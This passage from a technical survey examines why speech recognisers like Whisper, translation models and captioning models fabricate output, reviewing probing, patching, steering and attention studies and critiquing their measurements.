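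A better test would copy Dankers and Raunak's design. Researchers could train two identical recognisers from scratch on the same audio, one with Whisper's transcripts and one with human transcripts, and run both on recordings without speech. If both fabricated equally often, the cause would be something they share, such as the lack of empty transcripts. If the first fabricated more, and produced the phrases Whisper often invents, that would be evidence that it inherited the problem from Whisper's transcripts. Running the test with and without the filters would show how much they help.

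### Rewarding accurate captions

Researchers can also let a model write its own output and reward it for accuracy, rather than changing the training examples. The choice of reward matters. Rohrbach and colleagues found that the TopDown captioning model invented objects more often when it was rewarded for captions that resembled human ones. Nguyen and colleagues instead rewarded InstructBLIP for its F1 score on objects, which penalizes both invented and missing objects.

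The model receives this score only when the caption is complete, and it could earn a high score with a bare list of objects. To prevent that, they subtracted a penalty at every word:

reward = F1 at the end of the caption − λ × D(new model ‖ original model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions for the next word, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can therefore change what it mentions, but loses reward if its writing differs too much from the original model's.

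The training left InstructBLIP's own weights fixed and adjusted only 20 artificial tokens placed before the user's request, plus a small component needed for the training itself. This reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 59.1% to 17.8%. Hand-written instructions to avoid such errors reduced the share only to 45.1%, and the captions then mentioned 63.1% of the objects present instead of 71.3%.

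Since the weights didn't change, InstructBLIP could already write more accurate captions than it normally did. Much of its fabrication must have come from how it used the visual information it had, not from failing to recognise the objects.

The main results may overstate the improvement, because the reward and the test both use COCO's 80 kinds of object. A model could learn to stop inventing those and still invent others. Nguyen and colleagues also trained and tested the model on Visual Genome, which has more objects per image, using a measure that isn't limited to COCO's categories. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 72.0% to 43.0%. They trained each model only once, so it's unclear how much these figures would vary from run to run, but LLaVA also improved on COCO, from 62.7% to 22.2%.

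## Evidence from inside speech recognisers

Retraining can change how often a recogniser fabricates text, but it doesn't show which part of the network produces the fabrications. To find out, researchers study activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Whisper large-v3 has 32 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers. Each layer takes a list of 1,280 numbers for every position and passes an updated list to the next layer. A position is a short stretch of sound in the encoder and a token in the decoder.

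Some studies only read a model's activations, while others change them as the model runs. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) points out that reading activations reveals only their correlations with a task, while changing them can establish cause. It adds that research on speech and audio models still relies heavily on reading activations.

### Probes, patching and steering

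A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer. Researchers run the model on labelled recordings, leave its weights alone and train the probe to predict the labels. For a list of activations h, the probe computes

score = w · h + b

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight from the list w, then adds up the products and a constant b to get a score. With two possible labels, a positive score means one and a negative score means the other. If the probe works on new recordings, the layer contains information about the label in an easily extracted form, though later layers may not use it.

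Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure as three runs:

- a clean run, in which the researchers save the activations;
- a corrupt run, in which they destroy part of the input and the output changes;
- a patched run, which repeats the corrupt run but restores one saved activation.

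The more the output returns to that of the clean run, the more that component matters. For audio, the corrupt run can replace the recording with silence. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting an activation from a disruptive recording into an ordinary run. The general formula is

a′ = (1 − α) × a + α × a_ref

where a is the component's own activation, a_ref is the one from the other run and α sets how much of it to use. Setting the activation to zero instead is called ablation or masking.

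Steering adds the same direction to the activations whatever the recording:

h′ = h + α × v

The direction v is often a difference between two averages, such as the average activations for clips that produce no text minus the average for clips that produce invented text. A larger α moves the activations further towards the first group.

### A signal for speech in the decoder

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, applied these methods to Whisper large-v3 and to Qwen2-Audio, which connects Whisper's encoder to a large language model. They used one probe to distinguish speech from non-speech based on the decoder's activations at the last token of each transcript. The data were 400 recordings of speech and 400 without speech, with a focus on non-speech clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probe's accuracy was 100% in layers 10 to 28 and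 99.17% in layer 31.

This suggests that Whisper has the information it needs to leave the transcript empty and writes text anyway. But by the last token, the decoder has already processed its own transcript, so the probe could have separated many of the clips by their text. Whisper's hallucinations over noise are mostly short stock phrases, while the speech came from collections such as audiobook readings. The probe could also have picked up any differences in recording quality, since the speech and non-speech clips came from different collections. A probe at the start of decoding, where Whisper computes its no-speech probability, would rule out the transcript as an explanation.

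Glazer and colleagues trained another probe to predict hallucinations, using Whisper's transcripts of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings. They compared 150 perfect transcripts with the 200 that had the highest WERs, after checking that the two groups had similar text lengths. The probe was most accurate in layer 22, at 93.4%. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, it reached 88.1% in the same layer.

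High-WER transcripts are a poor proxy for hallucinations. Whisper gets about 2% of the words wrong on this set of 2,620 recordings. Even if the 200 worst transcripts contained every error and were of average length, their average WER would be about 28%. Most of them must therefore be largely correct, with some mistakes. The probe detects poor transcription, which may or may not involve invented text.

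Results are weaker with human labels. Jasiński and colleagues trained linear probes on hallucinations that annotators had marked in business calls, and the best AUC was 81–82%, in decoder layers 14 to 16. The first six layers and the last five were clearly worse. Averaging the activations over the whole transcript worked better than taking their highest values, so the signal seems to be a general shift rather than a spike at one invented word.

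Jasiński and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the outputs of the decoder's self-attention, cross-attention and complete layer. The networks' F1 scores were all between 63.6% and 66.1%. Information about hallucination is spread widely through the decoder, which helps a detector but makes it hard to trace hallucination to one part.

### Expectations about meaning in the encoder

People usually describe the encoder of a model like Whisper as handling sounds and the decoder as handling language. Glazer and colleagues tested this with 700 synthetic recordings in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases. The researchers reran these cases, each time replacing the activation of one component with its activation for white noise.

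Patching some part of the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and patching some part of the decoder restored it in 126. In total, patching corrected 136 errors, so at least 120 could be corrected by patching either the encoder or the decoder alone.

Adding noise to the encoder made "lice" more likely. If the encoder handled only sound, the noise should have weakened the evidence for "lice" and made "rice" more likely, so the result is good evidence that the encoder also carries expectations about which word fits. But a case counted as corrected if patching any one of many components worked, and Glazer and colleagues don't report how often the same patches introduced errors in words that Whisper had got right. When two words are almost equally probable, many kinds of disturbance might switch the result. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), which patches a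 text model, controls for this by testing whether any different activation changes the output or only one from a correct run.

Glazer and colleagues also trained probes on the encoder's activations to distinguish spoken words from different categories, such as fruits and clothing. The probes averaged 85.6% accuracy in the last layer. Countries were the easiest category, but many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", so some of this accuracy may come from sound rather than meaning.

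Another of their experiments, on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese, fed the output of an intermediate encoder layer directly to the decoder, skipping the remaining encoder layers. With layers up to about the 22nd, Whisper mostly wrote nothing or a punctuation mark. With layers 20 to 27, it sometimes wrote a fluent sentence that started like the recording and then departed from it. For example, one speaker says "Yes, I need repose" and goes on to describe a troubling day, but the decoder, given the output of layer 26, wrote "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

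Loops appeared from layer 27 and were most common at layer 30. About 60% of the recordings showed this pattern, which disappeared only in the last two layers.

Whisper's decoder never received these intermediate activations in training, so the experiment doesn't reproduce what happens when Whisper transcribes a noisy recording. It does show that the decoder can continue fluently from partial information about the sound, as it did in the clip about bread and peanut butter. It also shows that the decoder can write nothing, at least when the activations look very unlike those from normal speech.

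The same treatment had a different effect on Qwen2-Audio, which output the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of the 400 recordings, in all three languages. Glazer and colleagues think the sentence came from a dataset of acted emotional speech. Since Qwen2-Audio uses Whisper's encoder unchanged, the difference between the two models' hallucinations must come from the parts after the encoder and how developers trained them.

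### Stopping loops through cross-attention

To study looping, Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself. In each of the 32 decoder layers, they either set the output of the self-attention, the cross-attention or the feed-forward part to zero or replaced it with activations from a recording that caused no loop.

Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the loop in 76% of cases, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Changing self-attention or feed-forward parts had no measurable effect. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own weights. Changing only head 13 in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%.

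The contrast between the three parts is stronger evidence about location than the probes, because if patching only caused general disruption, patching the other parts would presumably have stopped some loops too. However, Glazer and colleagues don't report how accurate the transcripts were after the loops stopped. A patch could end a loop and leave a wrong or incomplete sentence.

The decoder receives the audio through cross-attention. In a looping example, Glazer and colleagues found that the output of layer 18's cross-attention started strong and then declined, while the output of its self-attention stayed high. They hypothesise that the decoder loses its alignment with the audio and then continues from its own text. This would explain why changing self-attention doesn't help once the loop has begun.

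Other work connects fabrication to a loss of alignment. *NPUsper* (2026), a system for running Whisper on phones, uses the final decoder layer to track which part of the recording each token attends to. Attention moves forward through the recording for normal text but shifts backward for hallucinated tokens, so NPUsper stops the transcript when it detects a backward shift. The shift is a useful warning sign, though it could be a result of the fabrication rather than its cause.

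A decoder also seems more likely to loop when it gets too little detail about the sound, whatever kind of language model it is. When Ginjala and colleagues masked 30% of the audio in a collection of recordings, Whisper small inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in loops. Qwen3-1.7B, a recogniser built on a language model, inserted 1,353, with 3% in loops. But in two versions of Granite-Speech, which also uses a language model but compresses the audio much more, loops made up 49–57% of insertions. These recognisers differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression.

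### Switching off attention heads

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that make Whisper large-v3 produce text for recordings without speech. They used UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 clips of city sounds, each up to four seconds long. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of them, and for 55.2% that text was just "so". A CTC recogniser, which doesn't use its earlier output to predict what comes next, produced text for 13.5%. This is consistent with Whisper's decoder contributing to the problem, although the two models also differ in their training data.

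Each layer of Whisper's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, numbered 0 to 19. Wang and colleagues masked one number at a time and measured how many clips still produced text. Masking head 1 lowered the rate by more than 30%, and seven other numbers also lowered it. They then tried combinations and checked the effect on clear speech:

| Masked heads | Clips with text | WER, clear audiobooks |
|---|---|---|
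| None | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% |

They concluded that three heads account for more than 75% of the hallucinations, but the problem is less localised than that suggests. They later fine-tuned heads 1, 6 and 11 in every decoder layer. If the masks also applied to every layer, each combination of three removed 96 of the decoder's 640 self-attention heads. Head 1 in one layer has no special connection to head 1 in the next, so the three numbers are a convenient way to choose heads and don't correspond to three mechanisms.

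The effects of masking are also not additive. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than masking head 1 alone, and adding head 0 to the best combination worsened both the hallucination rate and the WER. Wang and colleagues describe the 12 remaining head numbers as robust because masking them raised the hallucination rate. But the rate was already 99.97% before masking, with only about three clips producing no text, so it had almost no room to rise.

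To limit the damage to speech transcription, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the three heads instead of removing them. They trained these heads on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts and left the rest of Whisper unchanged. After five passes through the data, the model produced text for 15.5% of the UrbanSound8K clips, and the WER on clear audiobooks was 2.19%, almost the same as before. The number of outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91.

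Fine-tuning the whole decoder on the same recordings for three passes cut the hallucination rate to 0.01% but raised the word error rate on audiobooks to 100%, apparently because the decoder had learned to output nothing for any recording. Restricting the training to a few heads protected Whisper's ability to transcribe speech, but Wang and colleagues don't report fine-tuning an equal number of other heads. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from choosing heads 1, 6 and 11 and how much from training only a small part of the decoder.

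*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* showed that adjusting the feed-forward layers as well as attention can help Whisper stop, and that the benefit doesn't come just from having more trainable numbers. When the training data included spoken versions of phrases Whisper often invents, adjusting both kinds of layer with 14.4 million trainable numbers left invented words on 69.5% of real non-speech clips, compared with 89.6% when adjusting attention alone with 62.9 million. Without the spoken phrases, adding the feed-forward layers helped in only 7 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would give. Which layers need training seems to depend on the training data, so neither study identifies a fixed location in the model for the ability to stop.

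### Steering the encoder

Aparin and colleagues tried to prevent fabrication before the decoder receives any input. They first trained linear probes on the encoder's activations to predict which non-speech clips Whisper's silence test would fail to flag. Probes on later layers performed better, and the average AUC for large-v3 was 0.77 on the test clips.

Steering the raw activations hardly helped. Adding the difference between the two groups' averages at the last encoder layer lowered large-v3's hallucination rate only from 86.88% to 82.37%. Aparin and colleagues got a much larger effect with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero:

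z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is the original list, z is the longer one, σ is a function that keeps only some entries, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h. For large-v3, the 1,280 activations become 10,240 features, of which 50 are active at a time. Each feature is meant to correspond to one recognisable property of the sound, whereas a single activation usually mixes several.

They used a probe on these features to choose the ten that best predicted hallucination. They then lowered the features associated with it and raised those associated with its absence:

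z′ = z + α × s × z̄

For each feature, s is −1, 0 or +1, and z̄ is the feature's average value, which keeps the change in proportion. The autoencoder turns z′ back into ordinary activations, and Whisper continues from there. Steering layers 26 and 32 cut the rate from 86.88% to 27.33% across 26,963 clips.

Steering raised error rates most in Chinese. The WER on clear English audiobooks rose from 2.11% to 3.70%, while the character error rate on two Chinese collections rose from 9.29% to 59.92% and from 10.54% to 66.24%. Part of this increase comes from the autoencoder itself, which Aparin and colleagues say was not trained on Chinese speech. Running the activations through it without steering roughly doubled the Chinese error rates on average.

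Their measure counts a clip as hallucinated if Whisper's two-part filter for silence would keep the output. A lower hallucination rate therefore means that the filter would reject more clips, but Whisper could still be producing the same words.

A low rate can also mean that steering has broken the recogniser. Steering the first encoder layer of Whisper small lowered its rate from 72.6% to 0.9%, but left it with a WER of 124% on clear audiobooks. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of Whisper small, also found that strong steering broke the recogniser. Moderate steering cut the average share of non-speech clips that Whisper classified as speech from 0.37 to 0.11, with little effect on the WER. Tripling the strength brought that share close to zero but raised the WER to 98.4%.

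### Removing directions from the decoder

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, removed information from the decoder instead of adding a direction to the encoder. They started with 1,200 clips of environmental sounds and split them by whether Whisper wrote text or correctly produced none. They subtracted the decoder activations of clips in the second group from those in the first and found the few directions that captured most of the differences. With these directions as the rows of a matrix B, the change at one decoder layer is

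h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

The product hBᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction in B, and multiplying by B turns this back into a list of activations to subtract. Suppose h is (3, 4) and B contains the single direction (1, 0). With α = 1, the result is (0, 4), so the method removes the first component and leaves the second unchanged. For Whisper large-v3, the method removed four directions at decoder layer 28.

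The tests covered three sizes of Whisper and three collections of non-speech clips that had not been used to find the directions. The average hallucination rate across the nine tests fell from 31.31% to 2.44%, so directions found on 1,200 clips also worked on other sounds.

But the method also made Whisper reject real speech. Before the change, large-v3 rejected almost none of the LibriSpeech recordings. Afterwards it rejected 10.5% of the clear ones and 11.5% of the more difficult ones. The medium model rejected 16.9% of the more difficult recordings.

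A gated version reduces this problem by removing the directions only if Whisper's original no-speech probability is above a low threshold, which is 0.05 for large-v3. With gating, the average hallucination rate was 3.74%. Large-v3 rejected 2.9% of the clear recordings and 1.4% of the difficult ones, but the medium model still rejected 10.0% of the difficult ones.

For users, an ordinary voice activity detector may be the better choice. In the same study, a system that removed non-speech before running Whisper had a higher average hallucination rate than the gated method on large-v3 (5.24% compared with 4.09%). But it rejected no speech, and its WER on clear recordings was lower (2.67% compared with 6.17%).

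Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that the projection works by raising the no-speech probability, which makes Whisper discard more of its output. They counted only the text that remained, so their results, like the encoder steering results, don't show whether the decoder would have generated less text without the filter.

### Encoder, decoder or the decision to stop

Four of these interventions used Whisper large-v3 and UrbanSound8K, which makes it possible to set them side by side:

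| Intervention | Study | Hallucination rate, before and after | WER on clear audiobooks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking heads in the decoder | Wang and colleagues | 99.97%, 24.10% | 2.12%, 3.57% |
| Fine-tuning the same heads | Wang and colleagues | 99.97%, 15.51% | 2.12%, 2.19% |
| Steering encoder layers 26 and 32 | Aparin and colleagues | 95.98%, 19.88% | 2.11%, 3.70% |
| Removing directions at decoder layer 28 | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 76.08%, 0.87% | 4.06%, 12.95% |

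The starting rates differ because the studies count different things. Wang and colleagues counted any text, while Aparin and colleagues counted clips that would pass Whisper's two-part filter. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded output based on the no-speech probability alone, which removes more output than the two-part filter does. The final rates therefore can't be used to rank the methods.

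Each of these studies may have found a way to prevent hallucination without finding its source. Suppose that Whisper writes text whenever e + d is greater than t, where e is how speech-like the encoder's output is, d is the decoder's tendency to write and t is the threshold for stopping. If e = 2, d = 3 and t = 4, it writes text. Lowering e to 0, lowering d to 1 or raising t to 6 would each prevent this, but none of these changes would show which of the original values was wrong.

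The evidence suggests that neither the encoder nor the decoder is solely to blame for invented text. Adjusting only the decoder stops most of it, and Qwen2-Audio produces different stock phrases with the same encoder. But changing the encoder also works, and the encoder captures some information about which words are likely. The evidence that the decoder's cross-attention causes loops is stronger, because the same patches had no effect elsewhere in the decoder. However, Glazer and colleagues didn't report patching the encoder in that experiment, so the loops could still start with the encoder's output.

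The decision to stop is the most plausible weak point for recordings without speech. Whisper can leave a transcript empty by outputting the end marker immediately or by producing text that its filter then discards. Full fine-tuning shows that the decoder can learn to stop, and the probes suggest that it has at least some information about when it should. For the medium model, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that just lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the average hallucination rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, while Whisper rejected only 0.8% of real speech. Part of that model's problem was therefore that its filter made poor use of a signal already available. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 did little for large-v3, whose rate stayed at about 46%.

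A probe's success in reading a signal doesn't show that the model uses it to make a decision. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested this with models that identify a speaker's emotion. Probes could read the emotion from parts of the activations outside the directions the models use to choose an answer. Replacing those parts with ones from a recording of a different emotion affected the answer much less than changing the directions the models do use.

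A signal that a model barely uses can still affect its output if researchers strengthen it. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studied models that encode tone of voice but make little use of it. Strengthening the direction that separates questions from statements reliably shifted a Qwen model's answers. The closest equivalent for Whisper is the encoder steering by Aparin and colleagues, who changed the features their probe had picked out and found that the no-speech filter responded. Nobody has done the same with the speech signal that Glazer and colleagues found in the decoder. Changing that signal at the start of decoding, and comparing the result with an equally large change in a random direction, would show whether the output of text depends on that signal.

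Even a perfect no-speech decision would not prevent some fabrications. Whisper makes that decision once per window, and a window that contains speech should pass. In many of the clips that Koenecke and colleagues audited, Whisper transcribed the speaker correctly and then added a sentence. To avoid adding it, the decoder has to output the end marker at the right point within the window. None of the three studies of non-speech clips tested this.

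## How much translation and captioning models use their input

Glazer and colleagues suspect that Whisper loops because its decoder loses its place in the audio and continues from its own text. Translation researchers have tested a more general version, the low source contribution hypothesis, which holds that a model hallucinates when its next word depends more on the text already written than on the source sentence. They estimate how much of each predicted word is due to the source, called the source contribution, and check whether it is lower in hallucinations than in correct translations.

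### Dividing a prediction between source and text

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, estimated this share with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the prediction:

- Give the score of the predicted word a total relevance of 1.
- Divide the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to how much each one raised its value.
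- Repeat this layer by layer until all the relevance has reached the source words and the words already written.

Leaving out constant terms, the rule for dividing relevance is

R(i←j) = R(j) × z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σₖ z⁺ₖⱼ

Here R(j) is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the value of neuron i times the weight that connects it to j. The plus sign means negative values count as zero. At each decoder layer, some of the relevance passes through cross-attention into the encoder and on to the source words. Attention layers don't fit the rule exactly, so Voita and colleagues use an approximation for them.

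In an invented example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives +3 from neuron A, +1 from neuron B and −2 from neuron C. A gets 0.75 of the relevance, B gets 0.25 and C gets none. If A received +2 from a source word and +1 from an earlier word of the translation, its 0.75 splits into 0.5 and 0.25. If B received its value only from earlier words, the source contribution is 0.5 and the earlier words account for the other 0.5.

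Because the measure ignores negative values, it misses much of the influence of source words that count against a prediction. Voita and colleagues also tried including negative values, but judged by eye that the resulting patterns weren't reasonable.

One study found that the source contributes less as a translation gets longer, with a large drop at the end marker. The decision to stop therefore depends more on the text already written than other decisions do. This could matter for speech recognisers that fail to stop, although the measurement comes from English–French translation. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

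To imitate hallucination, the researchers made the model continue from the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source contribution dropped at every position, even after a single random token. But they had supplied the unrelated text, so this doesn't show that a model's own hallucinations start the same way.

### Hallucinations caused by small changes

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced another measure, ALTI+. It writes the output of each layer as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and gives a token more credit the closer its vector is to the sum. Combining these scores across layers gives the share of a prediction due to each source word and each word already written. ALTI+ leaves out the last step, in which the model turns its activations into word probabilities, so it can't explain why the model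 chose one word over another.

To cause hallucinations, the researchers inserted an unknown-word token into the translation while a German–English model was writing it. They kept cases where the original translation had a BLEU score of at least 20 and the new one scored at most 3. The source contribution was much lower in the hallucinated translations, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the inserted token also disturbed the text already written, which may have made the model rely more on that text.

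Ferrando and colleagues also measured the smallest M2M-100 model and found a much lower source contribution when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the other direction. This fits Guerreiro and colleagues' finding that the same model hallucinated more often when translating out of English. But the two results aren't independent, because Guerreiro and colleagues' method also relied on low source contribution.

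In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) altered source sentences by misspelling words, capitalising them or inserting a token at the start. They collected 2,200 cases in which an English–Chinese model translated the original sentence reasonably but not the altered one. In one case, a few missing letters in a sentence about Republicans living abroad led the model to produce Chinese text about moderators' right to delete comments.

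One study used relevance propagation to test the low source contribution hypothesis against two others: that the model relies on only a few source words, and that it keeps relying on the same source words throughout the output.

The source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations than in the original translations, so this test contradicted the hypothesis that hallucinations have a low source contribution. The results supported the other two hypotheses. The hallucinations drew on fewer source words, mostly near the start of the sentence, and this pattern of source use hardly changed from one output word to the next. The score for how static the pattern was averaged 2.16 standard deviations higher in fluent hallucinations than in the original translations.

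### Hallucinations on unaltered sentences

Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these patterns in the altered sentences, then tested it on translations of unaltered sentences that bilingual annotators had labelled. Its AUC was 0.914 for German–English and 0.965 for English–Chinese. These figures fell to 0.766 and 0.800 when the classifier wasn't given how static the pattern was, so the static pattern is not just a side effect of misspelled input.

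This test provides little evidence about low source contribution itself, because the classifier used how reliance was distributed among source words and largely removed their total share. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) had tested the total share directly in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* by applying ALTI+ to Guerreiro and colleagues' labelled German–English translations.

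| Signal | AUC, fully detached | AUC, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Source contribution (ALTI+) | 0.987 | 0.849 |
| Average log-probability | 0.935 | 0.830 |

Source contribution was better than log-probability at identifying fully detached translations. With each threshold set to catch 90% of them, 67% of the translations flagged for low source contribution were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. The two measures were about equally good at detecting hallucinations overall. Dale and colleagues suggest that source contribution did no better here because they averaged it over the whole output, which can hide a few invented words in an otherwise faithful translation.

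Source contribution also helped to repair hallucinations, working about as well as COMET-QE for choosing among alternative translations.

The conflict with the result from altered sentences is unresolved. The two studies used different measures, languages and ways of finding hallucinations, and neither applied both measures to the same translations. A model could also rely heavily on the source and still hallucinate, if it used only a few source words and used them regardless of what it was generating.

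*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) also found the static pattern in Guerreiro and colleagues' dataset. The decoder's cross-attention moved less between output words in hallucinations (an average shift of 0.082) than in correct translations (0.124). In fully detached hallucinations, the same source position tended to receive the most attention at every step. A detector based on this had an AUC of 0.957 for fully detached hallucinations but only 0.508 for loops, about the same as guessing.

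Onyshchuk and colleagues found that attention in hallucinated translations was already static at the first word. The model has not generated any text at that point, so its own output can't be why it first departs from the source. The model seems to use the source poorly from the start, and its own output may then sustain the error.

### Testing parts of the translation model

If the problem starts with the source, the encoder could be the cause. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) trained an English–German model on news and tested it on TED talks. They then trained probes to predict the correct German words from each layer's activations.

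A probe predicted 39.0% of German words correctly across all the talks from the encoder's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words before any encoder layer processes them. In sentences with hallucinated translations, it predicted only 28.6% correctly. After the last encoder layer, the figures were 43.4% and 31.5%, so most of the gap existed before the encoder layers processed the words. This suggests that the model often hallucinates on sentences whose words it can't translate well.

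They also concluded that cross-attention is the most affected part of the decoder. At the last decoder layer, accuracy was 12.7 points lower for hallucinated sentences, and removing that layer's cross-attention reduced the gap to 0.8 points. But removing it also cut accuracy across all the talks from 68.0% to 5.4%, which left almost no room for a gap, so this finding is weaker than the one about embeddings.

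Both findings depend on a rough definition of hallucination. Yan and colleagues counted a translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words or word pairs with the reference. Their rule flagged 8% of the TED sentences and, in another test, 43% of sentences about computing. Many of these may simply have been bad translations, or good ones with different wording.

### Language models that translate

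These models all have an encoder and cross-attention. A large language model used for translation usually has neither, and processes its instructions, the source and its own output as one sequence. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) used contribution scores to argue that the lack of separate cross-attention is a weakness of such models.

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied a version of ALTI+ to Llama 2 and to Tower, a Llama 2 model trained further on translation. Each prompt contained five example translations before the sentence to translate. Another language model labelled the fully detached outputs.

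| Model | Direction | AUC of low source contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower | German to English | 0.973 |
| Tower | English to Russian | 0.887 |
| Llama 2 | English to Russian | 0.523 |

Low source contribution identified hallucinations well in Tower but was close to useless in Llama 2. Zaranis and colleagues explain that Tower's hallucinations were usually exact copies of example translations in the prompt, while Llama 2's were not. In one case, the source contributed about a quarter as much as the first example, and the output copied that example's translation.

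This complicates the hypothesis, because the model can rely on the prompt as well as the source and its own text. A low source contribution could mean that the model copied an example from the prompt or made good use of one. The result for Llama 2 also shows that a language model can produce text detached from the source without an unusually low source contribution, at least by this measure.

*Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) changes the activations of a small Gemma 2 model. In its examples, the model had replied to the source text or continued it instead of translating it, and strengthening one internal feature made it translate. This is causal evidence that the feature affects whether the model starts translating, but a model could start translating and still invent part of the content.

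### Image attention in long captions

Researchers often estimate how much a captioning model uses an image by adding up the model's attention weights on it. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this in *IKOD* for eight models writing detailed captions of 500 COCO photographs. The share of attention on the image fell between the first and last twentieths of a caption, by 53–80% in seven of the models and by 26% in InstructBLIP.

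Some decline follows from how attention works, because the weights must add up to one:

image share = A_image / (A_image + A_text)

Each A is the sum of the attention scores before the model scales them to add up to one. Suppose the image total is 60 and the text total is 40, so the image share is 60%. If the caption grows until the text total is 90, the image share falls to 40%, even though the image scores haven't changed.

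In all eight models, invented objects appeared later in the caption than real ones, by 4.8% to 21.8% of its length. They also received less image attention on average, but the difference ranged from 0.1% to 9.7%, and a 0.1% difference seems too small to explain much.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, measured the image's influence without using attention. At each word, they compared LLaVA-1.5's predictions with the image, p, and without it, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

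JSD = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q) / 2

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in NoLan. Both D and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) are zero when the image makes no difference. In a sample of 100 captions, objects mentioned after the first fifth of the caption had a much lower JSD than earlier ones and were about ten times as likely to be invented.

Divergence can be low even when the model still has information from the image, because it used the image to write the earlier part of the caption, and that text contains some of the same information. If a caption begins "a man riding a brown horse on a", the word "beach" may be easy to predict with or without the photograph, and it may also be correct.

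They also asked the model to name anything in the image in a single word or phrase, and used the probability of each object's name in that answer to judge whether the object was present. This method had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the probability of the same word in the caption. This may be partly because the probability of a word in a caption also depends on grammar and on whether the sentence needs an object at that point.

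### Comparing objects at the same position

A model's attention to the image falls over the course of a caption, and invented objects tend to come late. They would therefore receive less attention on average than real objects even if the model treated both identically. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) checked this in *HaloProbe* by comparing real and invented objects at the same position in captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for 5,000 COCO images.

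At most positions, invented objects received as much image attention as real ones, or more. Only when the researchers pooled all positions did real objects receive more. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which these invented figures illustrate:

| Position | Attention, real objects | Attention, invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 11 |
| Late | 4 | 5 |
| Average if 80% of real and 20% of invented objects are early | 8.8 | 6.2 |

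Captioning models also attend more to the image when they first mention an object than when they mention it again, and captions tend to repeat real objects more than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in image attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

This undermines using average attention to explain why a model invents one object and not another. *IKOD* compared objects at different positions in the same caption, so position alone could explain its attention gap. Falling attention could still make all objects late in a caption more likely to be invented. Controlling for position would hide that effect, because attention and position change together.

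The detailed comparison covered only one model, and it averaged attention over the middle layers and the 20 image patches with the most attention. Individual attention heads may still carry information that the average hides. To use it, HaloProbe trains one classifier on signals from inside the model, including the attention of each head. It balances the training data so that position and repetition don't give away the answer. A separate model estimates how likely an object is to be real from its position and repetition alone. If the two estimates are f and g, the combined probability that the object is real is

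p = f g / (f g + (1 − f)(1 − g))

For example, suppose the internal signals give f = 0.7. If the caption mentions the object early and repeats it, g might be 0.9, so p is 0.95. If the caption mentions it once near the end, g might be 0.4, so p is 0.61.

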